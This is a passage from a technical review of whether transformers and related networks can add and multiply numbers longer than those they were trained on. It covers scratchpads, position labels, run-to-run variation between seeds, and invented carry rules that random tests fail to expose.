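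The test was small. At the greatest length, it consisted of all 100 pairs in which each number repeats a single digit, such as 444 and 777, and ten random pairs. The researchers had found that repeated digits were the hardest cases. However, a carry never travels through columns totalling nine in these pairs, because if one column totals nine, they all do, and no carry starts. The random pairs would contain only short runs of such columns.

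The model's designers also helped it by giving its internal state as many entries as the hand-written program has states. They criticise Hou and colleagues for including the Turing machine's state changes in the training text, which they think leaves the transformer with little to do except memorise the algorithm.

Looped transformers repeat a step inside the network and write nothing down. They apply the same block of layers over and over, adding the original input back each time:

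H(t) = Block(H(t − 1) + H(0))

Here H(t) holds the vectors for all tokens after t rounds. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) supervised only the final answer and matched the number of rounds to the length of the problem. This worked better on longer inputs than the baseline methods did. The experimenter does not have to design the intermediate steps, but cannot read and check them.

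Looped transformers are not yet reliable at adding numbers longer than those they were trained on. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (June 2026) compared networks trained on binary addition with fewer than 20 digits. Ordinary transformers with 3 or 60 layers failed soon after the trained lengths. The best looped networks could add much longer numbers, but others with similar in-distribution accuracy failed almost as soon as the numbers exceeded the trained lengths. When the looped networks used a number of rounds that matched the number of digits, their accuracy on longer sums had a standard deviation of 12.2 percentage points between runs. The figures for the ordinary transformers were 0.9 and 0.5, because their accuracy was low in every run.

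These accuracies count a sum as correct if any of the tested numbers of rounds gives the right answer, so a user who has to choose when to stop would get lower scores. The researchers attribute the instability to the link between length and the number of rounds in training. When they varied the rounds at random by up to five either way, accuracy on longer sums improved and results varied less between runs. Varying them by up to ten lowered accuracy again. A stopping rule that the network learned in training gave the highest accuracy and the smallest spread on addition, but on other tasks the results were sometimes consistent without being good.

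### The order in which networks learn the digits

A transformer that writes its answer in the order of column addition may not learn the digits in that order. *Shattered Compositionality* (January 2026) tracked the error rate of each answer digit while small transformers learned to add four numbers below 1,000. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, even when they wrote the units first. A person would learn the units first, because each column depends on the carry from the column to its right. These networks also learned faster with the usual digit order, unlike those that Lee and colleagues trained to add two numbers.

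The paper's explanation is that the network learns the simplest correlations first. A 9 in the hundreds place of one operand makes a large total more likely, so that digit alone gives some information about the thousands digit of the answer. The units digit of one operand gives no information about the units digit of the answer, because the other three operands are random. Lower digits become easier to predict once the network has some representation of the carries into the higher columns.

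To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. Even after hundreds of thousands of training steps, the networks failed to learn the lower digits, and their error rates on those digits stayed close to the 90% expected from guessing. The same thing happened when the researchers kept the correct thousands digit but did not train the networks to predict it. This is good evidence that the networks depend on the higher digits to learn the lower ones, but it does not establish the order in which a fully trained network computes a sum.

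Larger networks and a pre-trained model with a billion parameters followed the same pattern. The researchers also tried two scratchpads that group the digits by place value. For 412 + 375 + 127 + 548, the longer one would be

100(4+3+1+5) + 10(1+7+2+4) + 1(2+5+7+8) = 100(13) + 10(14) + 1(22) = 1462

and the shorter one omits the column totals 13, 14 and 22. The two formats changed the course of learning in different ways, but neither produced a clean progression from units to thousands. Both start with the hundreds and never write a carry, so they leave the network to combine the columns in one step. They are therefore a weak test of whether a scratchpad can teach column addition in the human order. The paper itself suggests more detailed supervision of column sums and carries as a next step.

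## Multiplication

Column addition uses the same small table in every column, however long the numbers are, but in long multiplication the work in a column grows with the length of the numbers. Transformers therefore often have trouble with multiplication even at the lengths they trained on.

### What one digit of a product depends on

Number the digits of two operands a and b from the right, starting at 0. The product aᵢ × bⱼ belongs in column i + j, so

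total in column k = (the sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k) + the carry from column k − 1

The last digit of this total goes into the answer, and the rest is the carry. For 37 × 925:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×5 = 35 | 0 | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| Tens | 7×2 + 3×5 = 29 | 3 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 7×9 + 3×2 = 69 | 3 | 72 | 2 | 7 |
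| Thousands | 3×9 = 27 | 7 | 34 | 4 | 3 |
| Ten thousands | none | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The product of 37 and 925 is 34225. Its middle digit, the 2 in the hundreds column, depends on all five input digits. The 3, 7, 9 and 2 affect it through the products in that column, 7×9 and 3×2, and the 5 affects it through the carry. Of the six digit products, only 3×9 has no effect on it. Changing 925 to 924 gives 34188, which has a middle digit of 1.

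When two ten-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle column sums ten products involving all twenty digits, and the carry out of that column can be as large as 89. A column in an addition problem involves only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. Labels that match digits of equal place value also help less with multiplication than with addition, because every digit of one number has to be multiplied by every digit of the other.

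*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical version of this contrast. For an idealised type of transformer, it proves a limit on producing the middle digit of a product without intermediate steps. The limit holds for any positional encoding, which suggests that special encodings alone can't solve multiplication.

### Matching fragments of a calculation

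*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument that transformers do not learn multiplication. It represents a calculation as a graph in which each node holds a value and has arrows coming from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the input nodes are 7, 4 and 9. One node holds 7 × 9 = 63, which is split into the digit 3 and a carry of 6. Another holds 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carry gives 34. The final node combines 34 with the digit 3 to give 343. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest chain of steps. The number of nodes divided by the depth is the average parallelism, which measures how many values the calculation has to handle side by side.

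Accuracy fell towards zero as this measure rose. On products of two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT scored 55% and GPT-4 scored 59%. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, report the same 59% and give GPT-4's accuracy for other sizes, in per cent:

| Digits in multiplier | 1-digit multiplicand | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
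|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 75 | 58 |
| 3 | 100 | 93 | 59 | 24 | 18 |
| 4 | 98 | 80 | 28 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 96 | 60 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are for 2023 models that answered directly. Some newer commercial models solve such problems, but Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* that these models may be using a tool.

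To rule out a lack of practice, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million problems, which were all those up to three digits by three and four by two except the ones held out for validation and testing. The model did well on unseen problems of these sizes but much worse on larger ones. When fine-tuned on written-out steps for problems up to three digits by two, it scored almost perfectly at those sizes and failed completely beyond them. Training for far longer, which cost about $50,000 for the direct answers and $40,000 for the written-out steps, did not help with larger problems.

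They suggest that the models match fragments of the graph. To test this, they counted how often each fragment, meaning an intermediate result and everything that led to it, occurred in the training data. For example, the fragment "7×5 = 35, write 5, carry 3" from 37 × 925 also occurs in 47 × 625. Fragments from correctly answered problems were significantly more common in training than fragments from problems the model got wrong.

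This correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that follows long multiplication but sometimes makes mistakes could also make fewer of them on familiar steps. The count also uses the model's own working. Because the training examples contain only correct steps, a wrong step has no match in them, which lowers the count for wrong answers whatever rule the model follows.

Dziri and colleagues also found that, on four-digit by two-digit problems, a size left out of training on written steps, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed working that contained at least one error. This is harder to reconcile with a model that carries out the steps it writes. They suspect that the model had memorised input-output pairs from its original training text. They also found that models learn partial rules, such as getting the last digit of the product from the last digits of the operands.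 That rule is always valid, but it can't be used to work out the middle digits.

The paper also argues more generally that if each step has some chance of going wrong, every added step makes a fully correct calculation less likely, just as exact match falls with the number of digits. The same is true of a person who knows the right method but occasionally slips, so this argument is not evidence that a model has learned the wrong rule. The size of the effect depends on the error rate per step, which was very low for the adder that Hou and colleagues trained to write out its steps.

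Zhou and colleagues at Apple respond to the broader claim, as they understand it, that transformers match patterns and so fundamentally cannot learn systematic problem-solving skills. Their counterexample is counting from one number to another, where networks kept working far beyond the trained lengths. The rule is to read the two endpoints and keep adding 1 to the latest number until reaching the second endpoint, and they found some evidence that the trained networks follow it. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all tasks, but it doesn't show whether a transformer can learn to multiply. Their conjecture predicts failure on tasks that have no short RASP-L program.

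Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that writing out the steps differently might change their results, and that their budget limited how much they could train. Later experiments show that the format makes a very large difference.

### Direct answers at the trained lengths

Shen and colleagues trained a network the size of GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to write products without a scratchpad. Each training set had 300,000 problems, with the number of digits in each operand drawn uniformly. They compared four formats on operands of up to five digits:

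| Format | Accuracy, 4 × 4 digits | Accuracy, 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8% | 1% |
| Zero-padding to a fixed length | 73% | 59% |
| Product written units first | 28% | 2% |
| Both changes | 100% | 100% |

Padding gives short and long problems the same layout, so the network can apply what it learns on easy products to hard ones. With both changes and a maximum of 15 digits, accuracy was 100% for multiplying two 12-digit numbers and 84% for two 15-digit numbers. A training set of 300,000 problems contains only about 1,300 for each combination of lengths, so the network cannot have memorised the answers. With a maximum of 20 digits, results on the larger numbers were unsatisfactory, although Shen and colleagues had not tuned the training for that maximum.

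Too little data was evidently not the main cause of the earlier failures. Dziri and colleagues had also trained a larger network, GPT-2 XL, from scratch on 90 million products of two numbers with up to four digits each, using one token per digit, and it failed on three-digit operands.

But all of these scores come from in-distribution tests. Padding puts each place value at a fixed position, so a model that learned a separate rule for each of the 30 answer digits would score as well as one that learned long multiplication. The 15-digit result shows that a transformer can compute large products in one pass per digit, but it doesn't show what the network would do with 16 digits.

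Bai and colleagues studied a case in which ordinary training fails even when every problem has the same length. They trained a two-layer network on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with the units digit of every number written first. The network got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the highest digit. A 12-layer network did no better.

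A second network of the same size, trained on the same number of problems, scored 100% on 1,000 unseen problems. Its training examples at first included the intermediate steps, and the researchers removed eight tokens of these steps after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. This method is called implicit chain-of-thought because the network learns to answer without writing out the steps.

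Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time in both networks and measured the effect on each answer digit. In the successful network, each answer digit depended on the input digits as it does in long multiplication. In the other, some earlier input digits had too little influence on the middle digits of the answer. The researchers then trained a third network on questions and answers, with an extra output that had to predict each column's total, including the carry. It reached 99% accuracy without seeing the worked steps, which supports their diagnosis that ordinary training had failed to teach the column totals.

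The title of Bai and colleagues' paper suggests a more general failure than they found, since Shen and colleagues' networks did learn four-digit multiplication from questions and answers. Those networks trained on products of every size up to five digits in a common layout, whereas Bai and colleagues used only problems with two four-digit operands. The easy problems may have helped the successful networks learn the hard ones. The experiments also differ in number of examples and length of training, so the mix of sizes is only a likely explanation. Bai and colleagues did not test their networks on longer numbers.

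### A few long examples in the training set

Jelassi and colleagues found that relative position embeddings let transformers generalise from 5-digit to 15-digit addition, but did not work for multiplication. They trained universal transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of one, two or three digits. When the first number had six digits, the best score was 16.9%, for two-digit multipliers, and every network with three-digit multipliers scored zero. When the first number had seven digits, every network scored zero.

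The same researchers had more success with modular multiplication, where the network gives only the remainder after dividing the product by a fixed number. With a modulus of 100, the answer is the last two digits of the product, which depend on only three products of single digits, however long the operands are. One form of relative encoding scored 100% on this task at 35 digits. With a modulus of 1,000, the answer depends on six such products, and the same encoding scored 55.1% at 30 digits and 3.9% at 35. So these networks could handle much longer operands when the answer depended on only a small part of the calculation.

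For full products, Jelassi and colleagues added a few long examples to the training set, a method they call train set priming. With 50 examples of 35-digit by 3-digit multiplication among 5,000 training examples, the network scored close to 100% on both 5-digit and 35-digit operands. It needed only 10 added examples to reach 6 digits. Fine-tuning an already trained network on long problems took 1,000 examples, and the network could then no longer multiply 5-digit numbers. The number of long examples needed grew slowly with the training set, from 30 for a set of 1,000 to 100 for a set of 100,000.

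The training procedure, as described, appears to fix only the long operand in each "example" and draw a new three-digit multiplier each time. If so, the network trained on many more than 50 different long products. It must still have transferred something from short problems to long ones, because Jelassi and colleagues judge that the long examples alone would be far too few to learn from.

Once the training set includes 35-digit operands, a test on 35-digit operands measures whether the network can handle new numbers at a length it was trained on, rather than length generalisation. This ability is useful, but the test cannot show that the network has learned a rule that works for every length.

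Jelassi and colleagues' checks show that priming did not teach the network a rule for multiplying numbers of any length. A network primed only with 35-digit numbers learned no other length above five digits, not even the shorter ones. One primed with even lengths from 6 upwards learned the even lengths and failed at the odd ones. Priming with 500 examples spread over every length from 6 to 35 gave more than 95% accuracy at all of them. To test length generalisation in a primed network, experimenters have to use lengths missing from the training set, including those between the trained ones. Someone who tested the first network only at 5 and 35 digits would have concluded that it could multiply numbers of any length in that range.

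### Scratchpads with several sets of labels

By 2024, networks trained with position coupling on products of up to 40 digits by two could multiply 100-digit numbers by two-digit numbers. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) combined position coupling with a scratchpad, which allowed both operands to be longer than in training.

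They first applied the combination to adding many numbers, which is also the last stage of long multiplication. Without a scratchpad, the network has to attend to one digit from every operand at once, so each additional operand makes the step harder. Their scratchpad adds one operand at a time and writes each running total with the units first. For 57 + 48 + 96, the sequence is

057+048+096=000>750>501>102

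where the totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201. Each token has two position numbers. One marks its place value, as in ordinary position coupling. The other marks which number it belongs to, so that an operand shares its label with the running total it will be added to. Here 048 and 750 both have label 2, and their sum, 501, has label 3. However many operands there are, each step involves only two numbers.

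Cho and colleagues trained the networks on 2 to 10 operands of 1 to 10 digits and tested them on up to 30 operands of up to 30 digits. Their main network, with six layers and eight heads per layer, had a median exact match of at least 67.8% at every combination of sizes. A smaller network, with two layers and two heads per layer, had a median of at least 90.0%. Exact match here includes the scratchpad, so at the largest size the network has to get 1,023 tokens in a row right. Networks with the same scratchpad but with FIRE or no positional encoding failed completely on 13 operands of 13 digits. Without the scratchpad, the networks did not generalise beyond the trained sizes with any of the encodings.

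Cho and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer with four heads can represent this procedure, and that the number of operands and digits it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the token vectors. In their experiments, one-layer networks with two heads failed on longer operands, while those with four did surprisingly well.

For multiplication, the scratchpad has two stages:

37\*925=581+470+333=58100>52900>52243

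The first stage multiplies 37 by each digit of 925, starting with the 5, and writes the results 185, 74 and 333 in reverse. The second adds them one at a time, with each shifted one place further, to give 185, 925 and 34225. Each token now has three position numbers:

1. The first matches the digits of 37 with the digits of the three partial products.
2. The second matches each digit of 925 with its partial product, and identifies the numbers to be added in the second stage.
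3. The third marks place value in the final sum, so that the 4 in 74 counts as a tens digit there.

After training on operands of 1 to 10 digits, the networks had a median exact match of at least 78.55% over four random seeds when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15. The paper describes its gains as roughly two to three times the trained length, but in these multiplication results the gain is 2 times for one operand and 1.5 times for the other. Networks with the same scratchpad but with FIRE or no positional encoding had some success multiplying two 12-digit numbers. Without the scratchpad, networks could not handle even the full range of trained sizes with any of the three encodings.

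For multiplication, this is the strongest of these replies to Dziri and colleagues. The training problems contain no 20-digit operands, so the network cannot have matched whole calculations of that size. It may still match small fragments, but people also do long multiplication by combining familiar small steps correctly at new lengths. A program still supplies the labels, as in ordinary position coupling, and the test problems have randomly drawn digits.

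The scratchpad grows quickly with operand length. For operands of M and N digits, it contains N × (M + 1) digits in the first stage and N × (M + N) in the second, including the answer. The total is 310 digits for two ten-digit numbers and 840 for the 20-by-15 case. If errors in the larger case were independent, an exact match of 78.55% would mean about one wrong digit in 3,500. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* notes that the number of steps in scratchpads based on school multiplication grows with the square of operand length, while the minimum it proves grows only in proportion to the length. Shorter scratchpads may therefore be possible.

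### Changing the layout

In the single-author preprint *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that researchers have misunderstood why multiplication is hard. They usually attribute the difficulty to digits far apart in the input affecting the same output digit. Wei calls that distance a "mirage" that comes from writing the problem in a line and processing it with a transformer.

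The alternative is a grid in which, for two binary numbers, the cell in row i and column j starts with aᵢ × bⱼ, which is 0 or 1. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one row down and one column towards the first, so products of equal place value end up in the same cell. In the first column, each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next row. Every update uses only neighbouring cells, and about n steps produce the answer for n-bit numbers.

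Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a network that applies the same local rule to every cell, to carry out one such update using 321 parameters. The training data came from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and gave the correct next grid for intermediate states of the calculation. The network made no errors in tests on operands of up to 4,096 bits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits. Each test above 16 bits used 50 random pairs. Random pairs are a limited check, since an earlier network, the Neural GPU, could multiply long random binary numbers but failed on specially chosen ones.

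"Mirage" is a slight overstatement, because the middle digit of 37 × 925 depends on all five input digits in any layout. The grid removes the need to combine distant digits in a single step, because their values move towards each other over many steps. Wei does not count this movement as long-range dependency, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. The grid also supplies every digit product in advance, and the training examples include the correct update, so the network has much less to learn than a transformer trained on questions and answers.

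Wei also trained five other networks, including transformers with and without rotary encoding, on the same grids. All five predicted single updates with 100% accuracy, but when they had to apply their own updates repeatedly, accuracy fell to zero on numbers longer than those in training. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention weights that change with the size of the grid. Testing single updates at the trained sizes did not distinguish these networks from the one that could multiply 4,096-bit numbers.

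## Same training score, different behaviour: random seeds

Wei's networks differed in design, so their different behaviour on longer numbers is not surprising. Networks with the same design and training examples can also behave differently if they are trained with different random seeds. The seed determines the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. Much of the evidence on addition comes from Zhou and colleagues at DeepMind, whose best network got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right after training on numbers of up to 40 digits.

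### The recipe and its parts

The network has 25 million parameters in six layers and trained for 50,000 steps on a set of 30 million problems. Each problem used two randomly drawn numbers of the same length, with every length from 1 to 40 digits equally likely. The recipe combines FIRE, randomised positions, the reversed format and index hints. The hints come from an ordered list of 102 symbols. Each problem uses a stretch of the list starting at a random place, so short problems together cover all the symbols.

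Zhou and colleagues then varied the recipe, with five or ten runs for each version, and mostly compared the best runs:

| Change to the recipe | Best result after training on up to 40 digits |
|---|---|
| RoPE, KerpleLog or no encoding instead of FIRE | Accuracy drops visibly beyond 60 digits |
| No index hints | No encoding works beyond 40 digits, and FIRE does badly even at 40 |
| Leading digit first | FIRE declines beyond 60 digits |
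| No randomised positions | FIRE does much worse, KerpleLog much better |
| Filler tokens at random places between digits | FIRE and no encoding do much worse, RoPE and KerpleLog slightly better |
| 268 million parameters | FIRE does worse |

KerpleLog is a relative encoding that lowers the attention score by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the distance between tokens. Several of these changes help with one encoding and harm with another, so a test of a change in one setup is weak evidence of how it will work in a different one.

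Networks without hints again seem to misalign the operands. After training on numbers of up to ten digits, they often summed digits next to the correct ones when given eleven-digit numbers. Writing the operands as pairs of matching digits did not help, because the errors then moved to neighbouring places in the answer.

Training length also had a large effect on how far the networks could generalise:

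| Longest training numbers | Longest numbers added well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 |

The last ratio may be an understatement, because the test stopped at 100 digits. The networks trained on up to ten digits had 120 million examples, four times as many as those trained on up to 40, so a shortage of examples does not explain the poor results at the top of the table. An experimenter who had stopped at 20 digits might have concluded that the recipe hardly worked. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee derive theoretical bounds on how long the training examples must be.

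### Ten runs with the same score

To measure the effect of the initial weights, Zhou and colleagues trained ten models with the full recipe, using the same data in the same order. After 10,000 steps, all ten had a training loss close to zero and perfect in-distribution accuracy. At 100 digits, accuracy was nearly perfect for the best model, close to zero for two, and varied widely among the others.

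The in-distribution scores could not have identified the good runs, because they were all the same. Such scores are more informative in some other areas, such as image classification. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, with accuracy on a related collection, CIFAR-10.2, and found that the two fell almost exactly on a straight line across different model sizes, training times and amounts of data. A relationship of that kind cannot distinguish between addition runs that all score 100% on the familiar problems.

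Accuracy on longer sums also depends on when training stops. In-distribution accuracy was nearly perfect early on, but accuracy on longer sums kept changing from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to the next. With FIRE, it mostly rose but fluctuated considerably, and with the other encodings it was more erratic. Some runs suddenly improved on long sums while their in-distribution accuracy stayed the same.

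Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, found the same instability with a different way of extending length. They trained networks on units-first addition of up to 16 digits and on two easier tasks of up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. Networks trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits, but some of those trained on all three tasks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Five runs that differed only in their initial weights gave noticeably different results, and accuracy between 17 and 32 digits fluctuated during training.

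The usual remedies for unreliable training did little to help in the DeepMind experiments. Stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small, slightly raised the chance of a good run. Randomly switching off 20% of the network's units during training made length generalisation much worse. Increasing the model's size to 268 million parameters did not noticeably reduce the spread between seeds.

### Initial weights or data order

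Zhou and colleagues separated the two sources of randomness by running all 15 combinations of three sets of initial weights and five data orders. Results varied considerably between data orders even with the same initial weights, but some initial weights gave good results with every order. The researchers suggest that these weights are "lucky", like a winning lottery ticket.

Three sets of weights are too few to establish this, because one set could easily look lucky by chance. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of succeeding whatever its initial weights, which is roughly the share of the ten earlier runs that avoided near-zero accuracy. Then there is about a 70% chance that at least one of the three sets succeeds with all five data orders.

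Later experiments on other tasks suggest that a seed's success often depends on the combination of initial weights and data order. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) took the initial weights and data orders of ten seeds and trained networks on all 90 new pairings. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (the correlation was −0.12), or how well its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). Each pairing was run only once, so some of the differences may have other causes, but if some initial weights were consistently better, there should have been a clear correlation. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that initial weights and data order had about equal influence on out-of-distribution accuracy and none on in-distribution accuracy. *Stabilizing Extrapolation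 in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* found that fixing either source of randomness did not remove the instability in the looped transformers described earlier.

### Two hundred runs at each size

Ten runs can show that results vary, but they measure the success rate only roughly. If eight of ten succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes. The task was again units-first addition with index hints, but the networks used RoPE. They were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers.

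At many sizes, the networks formed two clusters, one that added 40-digit numbers well and one that did badly, with few networks in between. The smallest networks all failed. The successful cluster appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, and its share then grew gradually with size. A cluster of failures remained even among the largest networks.

Exact match could exaggerate such a split because it is all-or-nothing. Zhao and colleagues therefore also took the network's loss on the token it predicted worst in each problem and averaged it over problems. This measure changes smoothly, and the two clusters were still visible, particularly at sizes where both successes and failures were common, so exact-match scoring did not create them.

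When results form two clusters, the average over runs can be a score that hardly any network gets. If half the runs score 95% and half score 5%, the average is 50%. A single run is also misleading, because it probably comes from the larger cluster. The share of successful runs rose steadily with network size, but the most common result switched from failure to success at a certain size. Someone who trained one network per size could mistake this switch for a sudden gain in ability.

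On a second task, counting from one number to another, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. It fell at first because a smaller proportion of runs succeeded. Among the successful runs, average accuracy rose throughout.

### What a failing run has learned

These experiments establish that in-distribution accuracy does not determine what a network does with longer numbers. The spread between runs does not show that each failing network has learned a definite proxy algorithm, and for addition the errors mostly suggest something less definite.

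Zhou and colleagues examined the wrong answers of their FIRE networks on 100-digit sums. Excluding the two runs with near-zero accuracy, more than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. Averaged over the runs, errors occurred about equally often at every place in the number, although some checkpoints made more errors at particular places. Errors were also about as common with a carry as without one. The researchers found no systematic error and suspect that the mistakes come from occasional failures of attention. Networks with other encodings did fail systematically, by losing track of where the sum began or ended and stopping too early.

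The scattered single-digit errors resemble random slips, but they must become more frequent as the numbers get longer. If errors were independent and equally likely at every length, a network that got half of all 100-digit sums right would make about one error per 145 digits and get only 76% of 40-digit sums right. All these networks were perfect at 40 digits. Such a network has not learned a way of adding that works at any length and, as far as the errors show, it has not learned a simple wrong rule either. The two worst runs might have learned one, but near-zero accuracy alone can't show whether they did, since almost any wrong rule would score zero on 100-digit sums.

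A low score on a test where two known rules give different answers is much better evidence of a rival rule than a zero on long sums. Zhao and colleagues ran such a test with English questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, the correct rule moves the main verb's "does" to the front, while a simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". Every training question fitted both rules. On test sentences where the rules disagree, the correct rule scores 100% and the simpler one 0%, and with some training mixtures the networks' scores clustered near these two values.

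In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers. All reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each network. Some still sorted perfectly, while accuracy in the others fell to about zero, so the networks had learned two different methods. Only the networks that needed both layers could sort much longer lists.

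The one-layer method has trouble when the numbers are close together, and it fails even on short lists of consecutive numbers, which the two-layer method can sort. Close numbers are uncommon in a list of 16 but become common as the list grows, because more numbers have to fit into the same range. If the numbers come from 1 to 128, the chance that 16 drawn at random are consecutive is about one in 10¹⁸. A random test at the trained length would almost certainly not include such a list, but a test of close numbers could distinguish the two methods without longer inputs.

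Once they had identified the methods, Gatmiry and colleagues could control which one a network learned. When the initial weights in both layers had the same scale, 26 of 100 networks learned the two-layer method. Increasing the second layer's scale by 30% raised this to all 100, while increasing the first layer's scale by 20% reduced it to none. Using both layers is not always better, because networks that relied on one layer generalised better to longer lists when the task was to find the smallest number.

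### What the best run hides

The 98% figure at 100 digits comes from the best of ten runs. It is good evidence that this kind of network can learn to add 100-digit numbers, but it doesn't show how often training produces a network that can. If each run had only a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten runs would still be 89%. With a 10% chance per run, it would be 65%.

Reporting only the best run also makes methods harder to compare. A method with ten attempts is more likely to get a lucky run than an equally good method with five. Zhou and colleagues report, for example, that a network with 5 million parameters reached 80% at 100 digits and did better than one with 268 million. Both figures are the best of five runs, so the difference could be due to luck. Best-run results are more convincing when they are negative. If the best run without index hints fails, all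 the runs without them failed, which is much stronger evidence that the hints matter.

The practice continues in recent work. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* averages each result over the five best runs among those with 100% in-distribution accuracy. This is reasonable for testing whether transformers can learn a language at all, but it leaves out the runs needed to measure how reliably they learn it.

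Picking the best run also requires long problems with known answers, because the in-distribution scores are tied. Without enough of these problems, a user might have ten networks that look equally good and no way to tell which one to trust. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) studies recurrent networks, and its evaluation is closer to that user's situation. It reports all seven seeds of its main comparison separately, and gives scores for the end of training and for the checkpoint with the lowest loss on inputs of length 40. Neither choice of checkpoint depends on the results for longer inputs, which go up to length 320.

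## Long carries: wrong rules that pass tests on longer numbers

Tests on longer numbers can distinguish good training runs from bad ones with the same in-distribution score. But experimenters usually draw the test digits at random, and random digits rarely produce a carry that passes through many digits. A network can therefore score close to 100% on numbers much longer than those it trained on and still have a wrong rule for carrying.

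### A rule that uses only five columns

Suppose a rule adds the two digits in each column correctly but computes the incoming carry from only the five columns to the right, assuming that no carry enters those five. The rule is exact for numbers of up to five digits, because the carry into any column then depends on at most five columns.

The rule also gives the correct carry for most longer numbers, because the five columns determine the carry unless they all total 9. Even then, the rule fails only if a carry enters them from further right.

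This happens in 999999 + 000001. The units total 10 and start a carry, and the next five columns each total 9 and pass it on. The rule gets the six lowest digits right, all zeros. For the seventh digit it checks only the five columns of nine, none of which starts a carry, so it writes 0 instead of 1 and the answer comes out as 0 instead of 1,000,000. The rule gets 99999 + 00001 right because the carry is one column shorter, and 999999 + 999999 right because every column totals at least 18 and starts its own carry. A test therefore exposes the rule only if it includes a single carry that passes through at least five columns.

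In a random 100-digit sum, the probability of an error is about

95 × 0.45 × 0.1⁵ = 0.0004275, or 0.04%

The three factors are:

- **95** is the number of columns in which the carry can start, since it needs five more columns to its left.
- **0.45** is the probability that a column starts a carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 total 10 or more.
- **0.1⁵** is the probability that the next five columns all total exactly 9. Ten of the 100 pairs do.

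For 1,000-digit numbers, there are 995 possible starting columns, and 995 × 0.45 × 0.1⁵ is about 0.45%. The rule therefore scores 99.55% on numbers 200 times longer than those for which it is exact. The same calculation for other distances gives the share of random sums in which some carry travels at least that far:

| Columns of nine that the carry passes through | 100-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums |
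|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 1 in 23 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 220 |
| 7 or more | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10 or more | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 22 million |

A test of 1,000 random 100-digit sums has about a 65% chance of containing no sum that exposes the five-column rule. It would need about 7,000 random sums to have a 95% chance of exposing the rule, but a single sum chosen for that purpose is enough.

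With 1,000-digit numbers, a test of 1,000 sums would turn up four or five errors on average, but an experimenter could easily mistake them for slips, because in nine out of ten only one digit of the answer is wrong. That digit is too low by one and can be almost anywhere in the number.

The five-column rule is invented, but real models can have similar limits. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that pretrained language models add as though they checked only one column for a carry.

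### The Neural GPU

An early example of this problem comes from the Neural GPU, a convolutional recurrent network rather than a transformer, introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015). It stores the input in a grid of vectors and repeatedly updates every cell from that cell and its neighbours, using the same learned weights everywhere. The number of updates equals the length of the input, so a carry has time to travel from one end to the other. After the last update, the network outputs all the digits at once.

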